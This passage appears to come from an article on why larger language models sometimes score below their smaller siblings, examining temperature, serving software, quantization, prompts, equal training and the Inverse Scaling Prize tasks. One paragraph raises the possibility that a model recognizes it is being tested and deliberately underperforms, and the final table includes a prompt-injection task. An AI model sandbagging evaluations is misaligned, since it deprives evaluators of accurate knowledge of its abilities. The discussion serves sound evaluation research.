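Too high a temperature causes a different failure. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The extra failures were mostly answers that reached the output limit or never stated a choice. Some began sensibly and then turned into random words.

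Size did not determine which models failed. Qwen3 1.7B lost less than a point, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 38. Hermes-3-8B, which has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but different later training, lost 19. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) also found that later training matters. The best temperature was lowest for a model with no later training and highest for one tuned to the task. That study combined many answers to each question, so its best temperatures may not suit single answers, but siblings with different later training may still need different settings.

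Changing the temperature within the usual range often makes little difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers moved by at most 0.46 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

Two models may run at different temperatures if the evaluator leaves the temperature unset, because defaults vary. La Rosa lists defaults of 0.6 in the settings file for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 in the program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. Mistral recommends 0.15 for some of its models.

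### Serving software

An open model needs a *serving program* to load its weights and run its calculations. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the choice of program matters by running five models on five popular programs and on a reference library, Hugging Face's transformers. The weights, prompts, hardware and 16-bit precision stayed the same, and all runs used greedy decoding. The table shows each model's lowest and highest GSM8K scores across the six setups.

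| Model | Lowest | Highest | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.9% | 78.5% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 84.5% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.5% | 90.8% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.1 |

The two largest spreads came mainly from unsuitable defaults in one program, Ollama. It added a hidden marker to the start of the prompt even when set to use the prompt as written. Removing the marker raised Llama's score by 8.3 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.4. Ollama also applied a *repetition penalty*, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. This is a bad setting for arithmetic because solutions have to repeat numbers. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points but Llama's by only 1.7. The DeepSeek model's two gains add up to more than its spread, so they probably overlap.

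Neither default changed Qwen3 4B's score. Its template doesn't use the start marker, and the penalty made no net difference. A bad default can lower one model's score by more than ten points without changing another's, even when the evaluator uses the same program for both.

*Numerical drift* remains even after the defaults are corrected. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Serving programs add numbers in different orders to save time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

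Drift had no consistent direction. Turning off *prefix caching*, which reuses calculations for text that several prompts share, raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points in Ollama, or seven of the 198 questions, and lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp. Repeating the run on the same program won't reveal this kind of error. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with twelve random seeds, and most GPQA scores did not vary between seeds.

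The same test shows how drift can change the gap between siblings. Qwen3 30B beat Qwen3 4B by 9.6 points with transformers but by only 3.5 with llama.cpp. Running the 4B model on llama.cpp and the 30B model on vLLM, another popular program, would have given a gap of 1.3 points. The larger model led on every program, but drift could reverse the ranking of two models with closer scores.

Results from one model family may not carry over to another. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of running three models of about 1B to 1.5B parameters. Under greedy decoding, vLLM matched the reference almost exactly for the Llama and Gemma models but not for Qwen2.5, whose scores moved by an average of 2.5 points. Ollama moved Llama's scores by 5.5 points and Gemma's by 1. When each program used its own defaults, about 39% of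 the variation came from the program itself, and the rest came from random sampling and the different defaults.

Settings within a single program can also change scores, even when in theory they should not affect accuracy. In *Attention to Detail*, Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026) varied three speed settings in vLLM for five models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and ran each combination 30 times. On LongBench-v2, a test of reading long documents, Qwen3-4B scored 37% to 43% with one version of the code for *attention* (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) and 20% to 35% with the other two.

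Zine and colleagues conclude that such settings can shift accuracy by amounts "comparable to differences between models of different sizes". On their programming test, for example, the best setups of Qwen3-32B beat the best setup of Qwen3-4B by only three or four points. The LongBench result is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 30 tasks, so each task counts for 3.3 percentage points, and the scoring rule gives a quarter of a point for an unreadable answer. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.4 and do not rule out noise.

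A model's text can change without changing its score. Verma found that changing only the attention code altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts, but many such changes are harmless differences in wording. Batch size can also change the text. In one test with greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B's answer changed at the 58th token when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. Comparing the marks on each question is therefore better than checking whether the outputs are identical.

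### Compressed weights

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. *Quantization* rounds them to fewer bits, often 8 or 4, so that the model needs less memory. The weights of a 32B model take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, while those of an 8B model take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. An evaluator with a 40-gigabyte graphics card can run the smaller sibling at 16 bits but has to quantize the larger one. If the larger model then scores lower, quantization may be the cause.

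Verma compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit version and repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, 16-bit | Qwen3-14B, 4-bit | Change in points | Change for Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.90% | 76.20% | −0.70 | +4.9 |
| GSM8K (math) | 94.31% | 94.92% | +0.61 | +2.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.80% | 84.76% | −3.04 | +3.0 |

The Qwen results alone don't establish that compression harms programming in particular. Mistral's scores rose on all three tests, and Verma treats those increases as noise. Qwen's loss on HumanEval was only five of 164 problems. If the two versions disagreed on only those five, the one-sided p-value would be 1/32, or about 0.03. Any disagreement in the other direction would make the evidence weaker.

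Heavier compression lowers accuracy more, and the loss seems to be greater for smaller models. When La Rosa reduced precision from 8 bits to about 3, greedy accuracy changed by at most 5 points for models of 7B or more but fell by 7 points for Qwen3 4B and 9 for Qwen3 1.7B. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a larger difference between model sizes at 2 bits, where Qwen3-8B scored 16% to 17%, while Qwen3-32B scored 60.6% with greedy decoding and 65.0% at a temperature of 0.6. The higher temperature reduced the share of Qwen3-32B's answers with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%, so part of the apparent accuracy loss from compression came from the decoding setting.

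The best check is to rerun the larger model at 16 bits, on rented hardware if necessary. Compressing both models is cheaper, but it may favor the larger one. If the 4-bit 32B model scores below the 16-bit 8B model but above the 4-bit 8B model, compression may have caused the original gap, or the 8B model may simply have lost more accuracy when compressed.

The evaluator should record the exact file of a compressed model. A label such as "4-bit" omits the compression method, the sample data used to tune it and the layers left at full precision, all of which affect the result.

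### Hosted services

When a company hosts the model, the evaluator may be unable to see or control most of these choices. Two hosts can offer the same open model at different precisions, and one host may compress only the larger sibling to save memory. Many hosted reasoning models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. If the evaluator leaves it unset and the defaults differ, one sibling may reason for much longer than the other.

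A *router* passes each request to one of several hosts. It may send two sibling models' requests to different hosts, or split one model's questions between them. Pape and colleagues point out that routers can also translate settings, retry failed requests and switch to a fallback.

The service can also change during a study. Anthropic, for example, re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new filter. A host can replace its serving software or change the numerical precision without changing the model's name. If an evaluator tests the smaller sibling in June and the larger one in August, such a change could look like an effect of size.

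To guard against this, the evaluator can alternate requests between the two siblings over the same period and repeat a fixed set of questions at the start and end. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the host, exact model identifier, date, all settings and any version code the service returns for each run. If requests go through a router, the evaluator should also log which host answered each one and, where possible, fix the host in advance. If the weights are public, running a sample of the questions on a local copy can show whether the hosted version scores unusually low.

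### Crossing the settings

Using the same setting for both siblings is a sensible start, but that setting may suit only one of them. If each sibling instead uses its developer's recommended setting, the effect of the settings can't be separated from the difference between the models. A *crossed design* avoids both problems by running each model under each setting. La Rosa's MMLU-Pro results for two Llama releases of the same size show why this design is useful.

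| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Lead of Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 points | −17.3 points |

The newer model leads at 0.7 and trails badly at 1.3. The difference between the two leads, 21.3 points, is the *interaction*, or how many more points the newer model lost than the other when the setting changed. With only 50 questions, the 4-point lead at 0.7 could be luck. The interaction is much less likely to be, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two losses do not overlap (28 to 48 points for the newer model and 9 to 25 for the other).

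The ranking of two Qwen3 models on GSM8K also changed with temperature. The 4B model led the 8B model by 96.0% to 92.7% at temperature 0.7 but trailed by 93.3% to 94.7% at 1.3. Each model gave only 150 answers at each temperature, so the gaps were five answers and two answers, and the reversal could easily be chance. On MMLU-Pro, the 4B model led at all three temperatures, so temperature doesn't explain the larger model's lower score there. Truncation or answer extraction is a more likely cause, because at 0.7 the software found no answer in 17% of the 8B model's outputs, compared with 11% of the 4B model's.

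The serving program can also be one of the crossed settings. Pape and colleagues found that the order of the models differed from the order with the transformers library in only one of 20 combinations of program and benchmark. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek 7B model by five questions with transformers but lost by one with LMDeploy.

For two siblings with public weights, the full procedure is:

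1. Record the exact weights, prompt template, software version, precision and hardware. Set every decoding option explicitly, including the repetition penalty.
2. Run both models at 16 bits on one reference setup, and check the exact tokens that each receives, including any hidden start marker.
3. Run each model under each setting in question, such as greedy decoding and the developer's recommended temperature.
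4. Repeat the runs on a second serving program.

Running two models at two temperatures in two serving programs takes eight runs and gives four comparisons between the siblings. If the larger model trails by a similar margin in all four, these settings are unlikely to be the cause. If the order changes between temperatures, the evaluator should publish the whole table, because each ranking holds only at its own temperature. If the order changes only between programs, the evaluator should first check for a bad default. If there isn't one, the gap is probably so small that numerical differences between the programs can reverse it.

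To compare what the models can do, the evaluator can run each at its own best setting. The evaluator should choose these settings using a separate set of questions and try the same number of settings for each model, because a model with more attempts has more chances of a lucky high score.

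## Testing whether a different prompt or more practice restores the larger model's lead

If the larger model still trails once the settings match, the prompt may be the reason. A shared prompt, like a shared decoding setting, can suit one sibling better than the other. Evaluators call getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, solved examples or training, *elicitation*. A fair comparison gives both siblings the same amount of elicitation.

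### Equal effort for both models

Evaluators may be tempted to take a shortcut and improve the prompt only for the lower-scoring model. Suppose the larger model trails with prompt A. The evaluator reads its mistakes, writes prompt B to prevent them, and runs the larger model again with prompt B.

| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 66% |
| B | 76% | 73% |

With prompt B, the larger model scores 73%, three points below the smaller model's 76% with the same prompt. The larger model appears to lead only if its new score is compared with the 70% that the smaller model scored with the earlier prompt. If the evaluator measures the larger model's improvement only on questions it failed before, regression to the mean will inflate the result.

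Trying many prompts on one model also gives it more chances to score high by luck. Suppose an evaluator tests ten equally good prompts on the same 200 questions, and the model's marks differ on 20% of the questions between any two prompts. The best of the ten will score about 3.4 percentage points above their average by luck alone. That is enough to reverse a close ranking if the evaluator tries ten prompts on only one sibling.

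A fairer procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of candidate prompts, including any that the developer recommends for either sibling.
2. Set aside some of the questions at random for choosing between them.
3. Run every candidate on both siblings with those questions, and pick the best prompt for each.
4. Test both siblings on the remaining questions, once with a shared prompt and once with each model's own best prompt.

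The two models may end up with different prompts, but both should get the same candidate prompts, the same questions and the same number of attempts. Engineers should also put equal effort into each model's prompt, because spending a week on the larger model's and an hour on the smaller one's would make the test unfair.

If the larger model trails with the shared prompt but leads when each model has its own, the original gap came from the prompt. The shared-prompt result is still useful to a company that plans to use one prompt for every model. If the larger model trails in both cases, the prompts tried so far don't explain the gap, though an untried one might.

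### How much the prompt can matter

Verma tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with five example orders and got scores of 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8%. Each score rests on 1,000 questions and has a standard error of only about 1.5 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the spread.

The lowest score came from the order in which the examples appeared in their source, which an evaluator would probably use by default. With that order, a sibling that scored 60% would look 24 points better than a model that can reach almost 70%. The test shows that order can matter a great deal, but Verma warns against generalizing from it because it covers only one model and five of the 120 possible orders.

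Using the same order for both siblings doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes earlier work in which the best order for one model was often not the best for another. Running both siblings with several orders and reporting the average gap and its range is safer. If the larger model trails by about the same margin in every order, the order isn't causing the gap.

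The choice of examples matters too, but its effect is easy to confuse with that of their order, because new examples usually come in a new order. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the two effects by giving every set of examples a default order. For classification tasks, it groups the examples by label and sorts them alphabetically. An evaluator can then swap in new examples under the same ordering rule, or shuffle the same examples.

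If larger models were less sensitive to such details, a badly chosen prompt would usually hurt the smaller sibling more. The best evidence for this comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, in which Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models from six families. They looked at how combinations of words affect an answer. "Green hand", for example, means a beginner only when both words are present. They hid different sets of words in a question to calculate how much each combination raised or lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer. Then they made a trivial change to the prompt template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and repeated the calculation.

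The sensitivity score is the average relative change in the most important effects, from 0 (no change) to 2. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the steadiest model changed a lot internally. Within a series, larger models were consistently less sensitive. Adding one solved example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity considerably, and further examples usually helped less.

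Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive to prompt changes than *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. This held even when both used similar numbers of parameters per token. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the prompt may send the text to different parts of the model. The trend of larger models being less sensitive may therefore not hold when the larger sibling is a mixture-of-experts model, such as Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B, and the smaller one is dense.

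These results are only indirect evidence about test scores. Many of the word effects changed while the model's final answer stayed the same, although models with lower sensitivity did tend to answer more consistently. A model with low sensitivity can also consistently do badly with a particular prompt, so testers still need to search separately for a prompt that works well for the larger model.

### The brevity study

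Hakim (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about size. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* argues that larger models need more careful prompting because they write too much, and the extra text leads to mistakes.

Hakim ran 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, with greedy decoding and a cap of 512 tokens. On 115 of the problems, the models of up to 10B beat those of 70B or more, by an average of 28.4 points. Hakim then reran three small and four large models on these 115 problems with three kinds of prompt:

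- The control prompt was the same as in the original run. For math and multiple-choice problems, it was just the question, followed by "Solution:" or "Answer:".
- The brief prompt asked for a short answer, such as a solution in under 50 words.
- The direct prompt asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
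| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Direct | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

When the prompt asked for brief answers, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1. The large models' median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability and that their wordiness had lowered their scores.

The results differ a lot between benchmarks. A negative number means that the large models led.

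| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 of 300 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 of 300 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 of 285 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| BoolQ (reading) | 34 of 300 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| GSM8K (math) | 13 of 300 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |

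In the study, large models did much better with a different prompt on a small set of problems they had been failing. The reversal in the paper's title happened on two benchmarks, with 24 selected problems between them. On GSM8K, a lead of 7.7 points is one problem out of 13. The result also doesn't reverse the whole benchmark ranking, since the large models were already ahead on 715 of the 1,485 problems with the original prompt.

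### Was wordiness the cause?

The brief prompt changed the format of the answers as well as their length. For the 68 of 115 problems that were multiple choice, it asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation", while the control prompt never mentioned a letter. Hakim's scoring rule marked an answer wrong unless it contained a phrase such as "The answer is (A)" or a lone letter in the last sentence. A model that knew the answer both times could therefore fail with the control prompt by naming the option in words and pass with the brief one by giving its letter.

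BoolQ offers a partial check because it was the only benchmark whose control prompt already fixed the answer format. That prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the small models' lead did not shrink when Hakim switched to the brief prompt, as we would expect if the format, not the length, had caused the gains elsewhere. But the brief prompt for BoolQ allowed ten words and asked for a reason, so it permitted a longer answer than the control prompt did. Hakim's own explanation is that reading questions require a model to connect several parts of a passage, so the extra text is useful.

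The answer lengths fit Hakim's account less well. If wordiness caused the failures, answers should be longer on the 115 selected problems than on the others. The difference in length was statistically significant only on BoolQ, where brevity did not close the gap. On ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where the gap narrowed by the most points, lengths did not clearly differ (p = 0.53 and 0.72).

Answer extraction may have affected the scores on the math problems. One of Hakim's printed rules accepts a number after "answer is", "equals" or any equals sign. A long solution contains many equals signs, any of which could lead the rule to extract the wrong number, and asking for only the essential steps leaves fewer of them. Verma's rescoring of saved GSM8K answers showed how much a rule of this kind can distort scores. Hakim's rule would also read "= 1,200" as 1, because it stops at the comma. Hakim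 lists other extraction patterns too, so it is unclear how often this one determined the score.

The small and large models also differed in training. All three small models had been trained to follow instructions, but one of the four large ones, DeepSeek 67B, appears in the paper's list of models only as a *base model*, which is trained to continue text but not to answer questions. A base model may respond to a bare question by writing more questions. DeepSeek 67B scored between 8% and 35% on the selected problems, depending on the benchmark. The difference in training can't explain the whole result, though, because the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 405B rose from 41.5% to 67.2%.

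Hakim chose the problems because the large models did worse on them, so almost any new prompt would probably have raised their scores somewhat. The threshold for selection was also low. A problem qualified if the small models' average was more than five points above the large models' average, and with only four large models, a single wrong answer moves their average by 25 points. Hakim also picked large models that showed the effect strongly, and therefore describes the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

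The study is inconsistent about which models it tested. The methods appendix gives 10 small models and 11 large ones, but by the paper's size limits, its list of models contains 19 small and four large. The main text includes Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B among the seven models in the rerun, while the appendix lists Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-70B instead. Both versions count Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek 67B as large, although they fall below the 70B limit. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to know which models Hakim used.

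Other evidence supports Hakim's view. Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the software had extracted all but three of the answers correctly (98.5%). If the brief prompt had helped mainly by making answers easier to read, the small models, which got the same prompt, should have improved too, but their scores fell slightly. Hakim also read 100 of the large models' failures and classified 76% of those on GSM8K and 82% of those on BoolQ as long, mistaken reasoning.

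The extraction check probably included too few of the large models' answers to rule out frequent errors on the selected problems. If the 200 responses came evenly from all the models and problems, only about 15 were on the selected problems, and about two of those were from the four models of 70B or more. An error rate of 1.5% over all 46,035 responses would be about 690 errors. Those four models gave only 460 answers to the selected problems, so errors could be very common there and still rare overall. This is a real possibility, because a problem was more likely to be selected if the software misread the large models' answers to it.

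Selection also weakens the argument from the small models. The problems were chosen so that these models did well on them, so the software could evidently already read most of their answers, and the brief prompt could make few more readable. Among the 100 failures, long mistaken reasoning accounted for only 43% on ARC-Easy and 41% on CommonsenseQA, the two benchmarks with the largest gaps.

The study is therefore good evidence that the large models could do better on these problems than they did with the control prompt, but weak evidence that they failed because they wrote too much.

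### Separating brevity from format

An experiment with four conditions could distinguish the two explanations by independently varying whether the prompt asks for a short answer and whether it asks for a letter.

| | No request about length | Request for a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| No request about format | 1. The question alone | 2. "Answer in one sentence." |
| Request for a letter | 3. "End with the letter of your answer." | 4. Both requests |

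For multiple-choice problems, Hakim's control prompt corresponds to condition 1 and the brief prompt to condition 4. The missing conditions, 2 and 3, would help distinguish between two possible causes. If wordiness is the cause, the large models should improve in condition 2 but not in condition 3. If the missing letter is the cause, they should improve in condition 3.

Scores could rise in condition 2 even if the models know no more than before, because short answers are easier for software to read. People should therefore mark the answers from all four conditions without knowing which model or prompt produced them. If the large models failed only because of the format, their human-marked scores should be about the same in every condition.

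The experiment should use instruction-trained siblings from one family, give every model enough room to finish, and try several wordings of each request. It should also include all the problems rather than only those that the larger model failed. Comparing how much two siblings change takes about twice as many questions as comparing two scores:

n = 7.85 × 2d / g²

In this formula, d is the share of questions on which a model's mark changes between two prompts, and g is the smallest difference between the two models' score changes that the evaluator wants to detect. If d is 20% and g is five points, n is about 1,260, so Hakim's full set of 1,485 problems would be large enough.

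A much easier first step, which requires no new runs, is to reread the large models' saved answers to the control prompt and count how many name the correct option without giving its letter. A high count would show that the format caused much of the gap.

### Giving both models the same practice

Some models do badly because they have had little practice with a type of question. A prompt can explain the task, and a few solved examples can help more. Such examples reverse some cases of inverse scaling, but training on thousands of examples prepares a model much more thoroughly. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same practice before the test.

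A developer can legitimately train a model on many multiple-choice questions, none of them from the test itself, and the model will then do better on any multiple-choice test. A model without such practice may score lower even if it knows just as much.

Researchers tested 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. They then trained all the models further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the newer and older models differed by only about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

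Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers gave only some of the older models this practice, those models outscored the rest by about as much as the newer models had, and the lead disappeared when all of them had the practice. The researchers also scored MMLU differently, measuring the probability the model assigned to the text of each option instead of showing the options and asking for a letter. The newer models' advantage fell from 6.8 points to 0.8, which suggests that they were better at multiple-choice questions but didn't know much more.

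Practice also made the effect of scale easier to see. Before practice, all the Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU, so making them larger seemed not to help. Afterward, they improved with scale much as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models did. Across the older models, a straight line relating MMLU accuracy to the logarithm of training compute explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after 64,000 examples. A lack of practice, and not only a lack of knowledge, can therefore make a scaling curve flat or uneven.

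Most of this evidence comes from comparing different families, and siblings usually get more similar training. But unequal practice can also distort comparisons within a family. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models with up to 14B parameters task-specific training for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it.

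Zhang and colleagues also looked at the Qwen models alone. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in their scores across benchmarks before training and 93% after. So if one Qwen model beats another on one test and loses on the next, unequal preparation may be part of the reason.

### What the training can and cannot reveal

If the larger sibling moves ahead after equal training, it didn't lack the capacity to do the task. But it may have lacked the skill before the training and then learned more than the smaller model from the same examples. Zhang and colleagues call the result after training a model's *potential*, and they recommend reporting it alongside the score of the model as released.

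A larger model that still trails after practice hasn't necessarily lost the ability, because the training may have gone badly. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used their standard settings, accuracy fell for several models, including Llama 3 8B, and they had to make the training updates ten times smaller. Using the same settings for every model can therefore be as unfair as using the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by trying the same three update sizes for every model and choosing the one that did best on separate validation questions.

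The choice of training examples can also change the outcome. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. An evaluator who used only one collection might favor whichever sibling that collection suited better.

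Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one labeled example, which teaches the model the format. The model then answers each test question several times, and the training rewards answers that agree with the majority, without showing the model the correct ones. In their tests, changing the labeled example moved the score by less than one point. Because the method trains on the test questions, they also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

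Wang and Heckel gave base models and versions with extra training in mathematical reasoning the same practice before comparing them. The extra training had seemed to add about 27 points on average to the 7B model's scores, but after equal practice the gap almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on the outputs of a much stronger model, which Wang and Heckel suggest improved its reasoning. A difference that remains after equal practice is therefore more likely to be real.

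In theory, equal training would also make rankings harder to manipulate. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game in which developers decide how much to tune their models for it. With current benchmarks, the game has no stable outcome in which every developer is content with its choice. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test produces exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

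The main practical obstacles to training are computing time and access to data and models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics chips to train their models, compared with about 400 to test them. Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models. For siblings with public weights, training is most worthwhile when the gap is large, the task has an unusual format, and better prompts have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

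All of these tests could fail if a model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, because it can get the same low score as a model that lacks the ability. Ordinary changes to the prompt may not expose this, since the model can underperform on every version. A low score that persists across many prompts is therefore weaker evidence of inability if there is reason to suspect the model is underperforming on purpose.

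## Tasks on which larger models really do get worse

Some gaps remain after an evaluator has dealt with chance, missing answers, misread formats, mismatched settings and unsuitable prompts. Passing those checks removes other explanations, but it doesn't show that greater size made the model worse. A positive case for a real decline has four parts:

- The gap survives the measurement checks.
- Larger models do worse in several families, so one developer's training mistake is unlikely to be the cause.
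- There is a mechanism that explains why greater size should hurt on this task.
- Altering that mechanism changes the decline in the way the explanation predicts.

Predicting where the decline will disappear is the hardest part and the most convincing, because it is much easier to invent an explanation for a curve after seeing it.

A larger model can also score lower without being less capable. In most of the known cases, the smaller models were guessing, and the larger ones had become good at something other than the task.

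### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Most of the classic examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran. It drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes. The organizers gave no second or grand prizes, partly because many tasks did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in the real world.

The contest organizers guarded against several artifacts. Contestants designed tasks using GPT-3 models, and the organizers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which exposed tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Paid workers checked samples of the answer keys and agreed with 98% to 100% of the answers. This check was essential because a true-or-false test with a reversed key would almost certainly show inverse scaling. For ten of the tasks, the software compared the probabilities of the answer options, so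 refusals, output caps and answer extraction could not affect the scores. One weakness is that Anthropic's chat-trained models received plain text instead of the dialogue format they were trained on, but the declines also appeared in models without chat training.

McKenzie and colleagues sort the tasks by four likely causes.

One cause is that models repeat memorized text instead of following the instructions. In Memo Trap, the model is told to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and is given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is "heavy", but the proverb continues with "fonder". Scores on this task fell with size in almost every model family. Larger models have memorized more text and seem to rely on it more when it conflicts with the prompt.

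Another cause is that models imitate bad patterns in their training data. The Modus Tollens task tests a rule of logic: if John has a pet, it is a dog; John has no dog; therefore John has no pet. This argument is valid, but people often misjudge such arguments, so a model that imitates people well may copy the mistake. In most model families, accuracy fell from near 100% to near 0% as the models got larger. But the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that always said yes would score 100% without following the argument. The drop therefore doesn't show that the small models could reason and the large ones couldn't.

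A task can also contain an easier *distractor task*. In Sig Figs, the model must round a number such as 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits, and the options are 94,000 and 93,786.33. The second option is rounded to two decimal places, which is more familiar. Small models guessed, while many larger ones consistently rounded to decimal places.

The fourth cause is misleading examples in the prompt. Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt first gives ten solved examples, all with correct answers, but in each of them the good bets win and the bad bets lose. In one test question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The expected value is

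0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

so David was wrong to play. A model that has learned from the examples to look only at the outcome will say that he was right. Small models scored about 50%, which is chance, and larger ones fell well below it.

A model that scores only 20% on two-option questions has picked up a pattern that the small models missed, because reversing all its answers would give 80%. The pattern usually leads it to the wrong answer.

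An earlier benchmark, TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), is often cited alongside these tasks. It asks questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and larger models gave fewer truthful answers than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues class this as imitation. But *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) notes a criticism that the questions were designed to make the largest model in the study answer wrongly. Selecting questions that one model gets wrong lowers that model's score more than the others', so the selection may explain some of the trend.

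### When the score turns back up

The contest's largest model had 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same prompts on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy in percent for every task except Prompt Injection, which is scored by loss, so lower is better.

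| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B with one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 84.1 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant digits | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 74.2 |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
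| Memo Trap | Change the end of a famous phrase | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 57.8 |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 52.7 |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 69.1 |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds information | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 47.9 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 24.4 |
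| Prompt Injection (loss) | Ignore a command inside the input | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation despite repetitive examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |

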